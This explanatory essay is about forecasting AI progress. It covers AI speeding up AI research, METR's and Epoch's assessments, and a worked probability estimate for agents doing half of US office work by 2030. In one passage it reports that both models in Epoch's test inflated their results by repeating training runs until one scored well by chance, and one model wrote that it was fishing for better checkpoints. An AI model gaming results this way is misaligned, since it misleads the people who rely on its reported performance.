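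In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates three beliefs that often go together: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world almost at once. Someone could accept the belief about self-improvement and reject the one about rapid transformation. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI hold roughly this view, expecting human-level AI soon but slow change in the physical world.

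### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure on 17 September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People still supervised the work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it published this and other measurements because outsiders can't see what happens inside AI companies.

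Narayanan replied that month that handing tasks to AI is not the same as making faster progress. A year earlier, he wrote, people had expected an explosion of software once AI could write nearly all the code. AI now writes nearly all the code for many teams, but they deliver software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, the whole job would still take 74% as long if people spent as much time as before on the rest, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. A bigger speed-up would have to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

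METR looked for such a speed-up directly. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, as Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate of pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so readers have to take some of the conclusion on trust.

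Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why a doubling would be a bigger change than it sounds. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods in turn takes researchers' labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C. In a simple model where both matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

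√(L × C).

If C stays the same, doubling that rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra then allows for good ideas getting harder to find and guesses that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. The researchers' own informal estimate is about twelve times. The result depends heavily on the formula. If labour accounted for 70% of discovery instead of half, the range of four to nine times would shrink to about three to five.

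Cotra calculates that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. People who extrapolated from the internet's burst of growth in 1995 and 1996 were far off, which is a reason for caution. But a recent cautious forecast about AI was too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

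The sceptics' best recent evidence comes from a test Epoch AI ran in October, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of training AI, and gave each 3,000 hours on specialised chips. It compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but only 15% after Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement.

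Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Two newer models that probably knew the human method still didn't match it. The test covered only one research problem, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

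These results can all be right, because AI may greatly speed up researchers who choose the questions and check the answers but still be poor at inventing methods on its own. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) similarly argues that most tests showing progress use narrow tasks with easily verified answers.

The best comparison depends on the claim. AI's own recent record is a better guide to its future abilities than the history of electric motors or the web because, unlike AI, neither helped to build its successor. Older technologies are still a fair comparison for how soon offices and hospitals will work differently, because the same kinds of people and organisations have to change. Self-improving AI might shorten that wait, but anyone who claims this should explain which obstacle it would remove.

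### Half of office work by 2030?

Suppose somebody claims that AI agents will do half of US office work by 2030. We have to define the claim before we can estimate its probability. It could mean that agents do half of the tasks, that companies employ half as many people, or that half the work would still get done if all the people stopped working. Cotra warns in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple a median forecast. A testable version might be: "In December 2030, AI agents will complete at least half of the work that US office staff did in 2025, measured in hours, without a person redoing it, according to a representative survey of employers." Nobody runs that survey yet, so people who disagree about the claim would also have to agree on who will run it.

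The claim then splits into three parts, each with an illustrative probability that assumes the earlier parts have come true:

- Capability: agents can do half of this work as well as an average employee, at a lower cost (0.8).
- Adoption: most office employers give them that work (0.4).
- Effect: the agents really do complete half of it, and people don't have to do it again (0.5).

The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16, or 16%.

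The estimate of 0.4 for adoption is probably too high, since electric motors and colour television each took about two decades to spread. A forecaster who keeps it needs a reason to expect faster adoption, such as that AI agents run on computers offices already have.

Current trends favor the claim but don't measure quite the right thing. If the share of US firms using AI kept growing at its recent pace, every firm would be using it in about four years, but a firm counts as a user even if it only uses AI to draft emails. The time workers say AI saves them is a more relevant measure. It came to 1.4% of working hours in the surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming, and would have to double a little more than five times to reach half. AI capabilities are improving faster, though *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities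 most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Several complements are missing. Agents need access to company records, employers need to know who is liable for mistakes, and somebody has to reorganise the jobs that remain. Above all, people need to be able to trust the results. If a person can write a report in an hour but needs 40 minutes to check an agent's version, the agent saves only 20 minutes, even if it writes instantly. Skipping the check is risky when models exaggerate their results, as Epoch's did.

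It also helps to ask what the speaker gains. A company that sells office agents benefits if customers think the change is close. Anthropic published its 26% estimate a few weeks before filing to sell shares to the public, although the figure could encourage governments to regulate the company. Sceptics have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book, due in 2027. Such interests are a reason to check the evidence more carefully, but they don't make it false.

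With the probabilities written down, anyone can see which disagreements matter:

| Change to the forecast | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 16% |
| Capability becomes certain | 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 20% |
| Employers adopt faster | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 28% |
| Most results still need redoing | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 6% |
| An optimist's numbers throughout | 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 53% |
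| A sceptic's numbers throughout | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 4% |

Proof that agents can do the work would raise the forecast by only four percentage points if nothing else changed. But the estimates for adoption and effect would probably rise too, because employers are more likely to adopt a very good agent and less likely to redo its work. If adoption rose to 0.6 and effect to 0.7, the forecast would rise to 42%.

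Finally, the forecaster should say in advance what would change their probability. For this claim, they might raise it to 35% if agents are completing a tenth of office work by the end of 2027, and lower it to 5% if agents are still completing less than 2%.

### When multiplying misleads

Almost any claim can look unlikely if it is split into enough steps. In 1995 a sceptic could have said that online shopping needed safe payment, good search, home computers, faster connections, reliable delivery and customers' trust, given each a 70% chance, and concluded that online shopping had a 12% chance of succeeding. This calculation treats the steps as unrelated, but success with one often helps the others. Once people could pay safely, for instance, they had more reason to trust online shops.

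It also assumes that the outcome can happen in only one way. In the office example, there is a 48% chance that agents are capable but most employers hold back (0.8 × 0.6). If there is a 10% chance that employees then quietly hand over half of their work to agents, that adds almost five points and brings the total to 21%. Listing many ways in which something might happen can have the opposite effect, making it seem likelier than it is. A sensible check is to estimate the probability of the whole claim directly as well, and find out why the two answers differ.

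A low probability isn't always a reason to do nothing. Suppose a state could spend $10 million now on plans to retrain office workers, and the plans would save it $200 million if agents took over half of office work. At a 16% probability, the expected saving is $32 million, and the plans are worth paying for at any probability above 5%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a case with much higher stakes. Kokotajlo gives a probability of over 50% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20%. They agree that either probability is high enough to justify a serious plan.

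This reasoning can justify too much, since anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh any expense. The estimated probability needs some evidence, and the preparation has to be likely to help. Spending is easier to defend when it would be useful in several outcomes. A college that teaches students to check an AI agent's work will probably not regret it, even if agents are doing only a tenth of office work in 2030.
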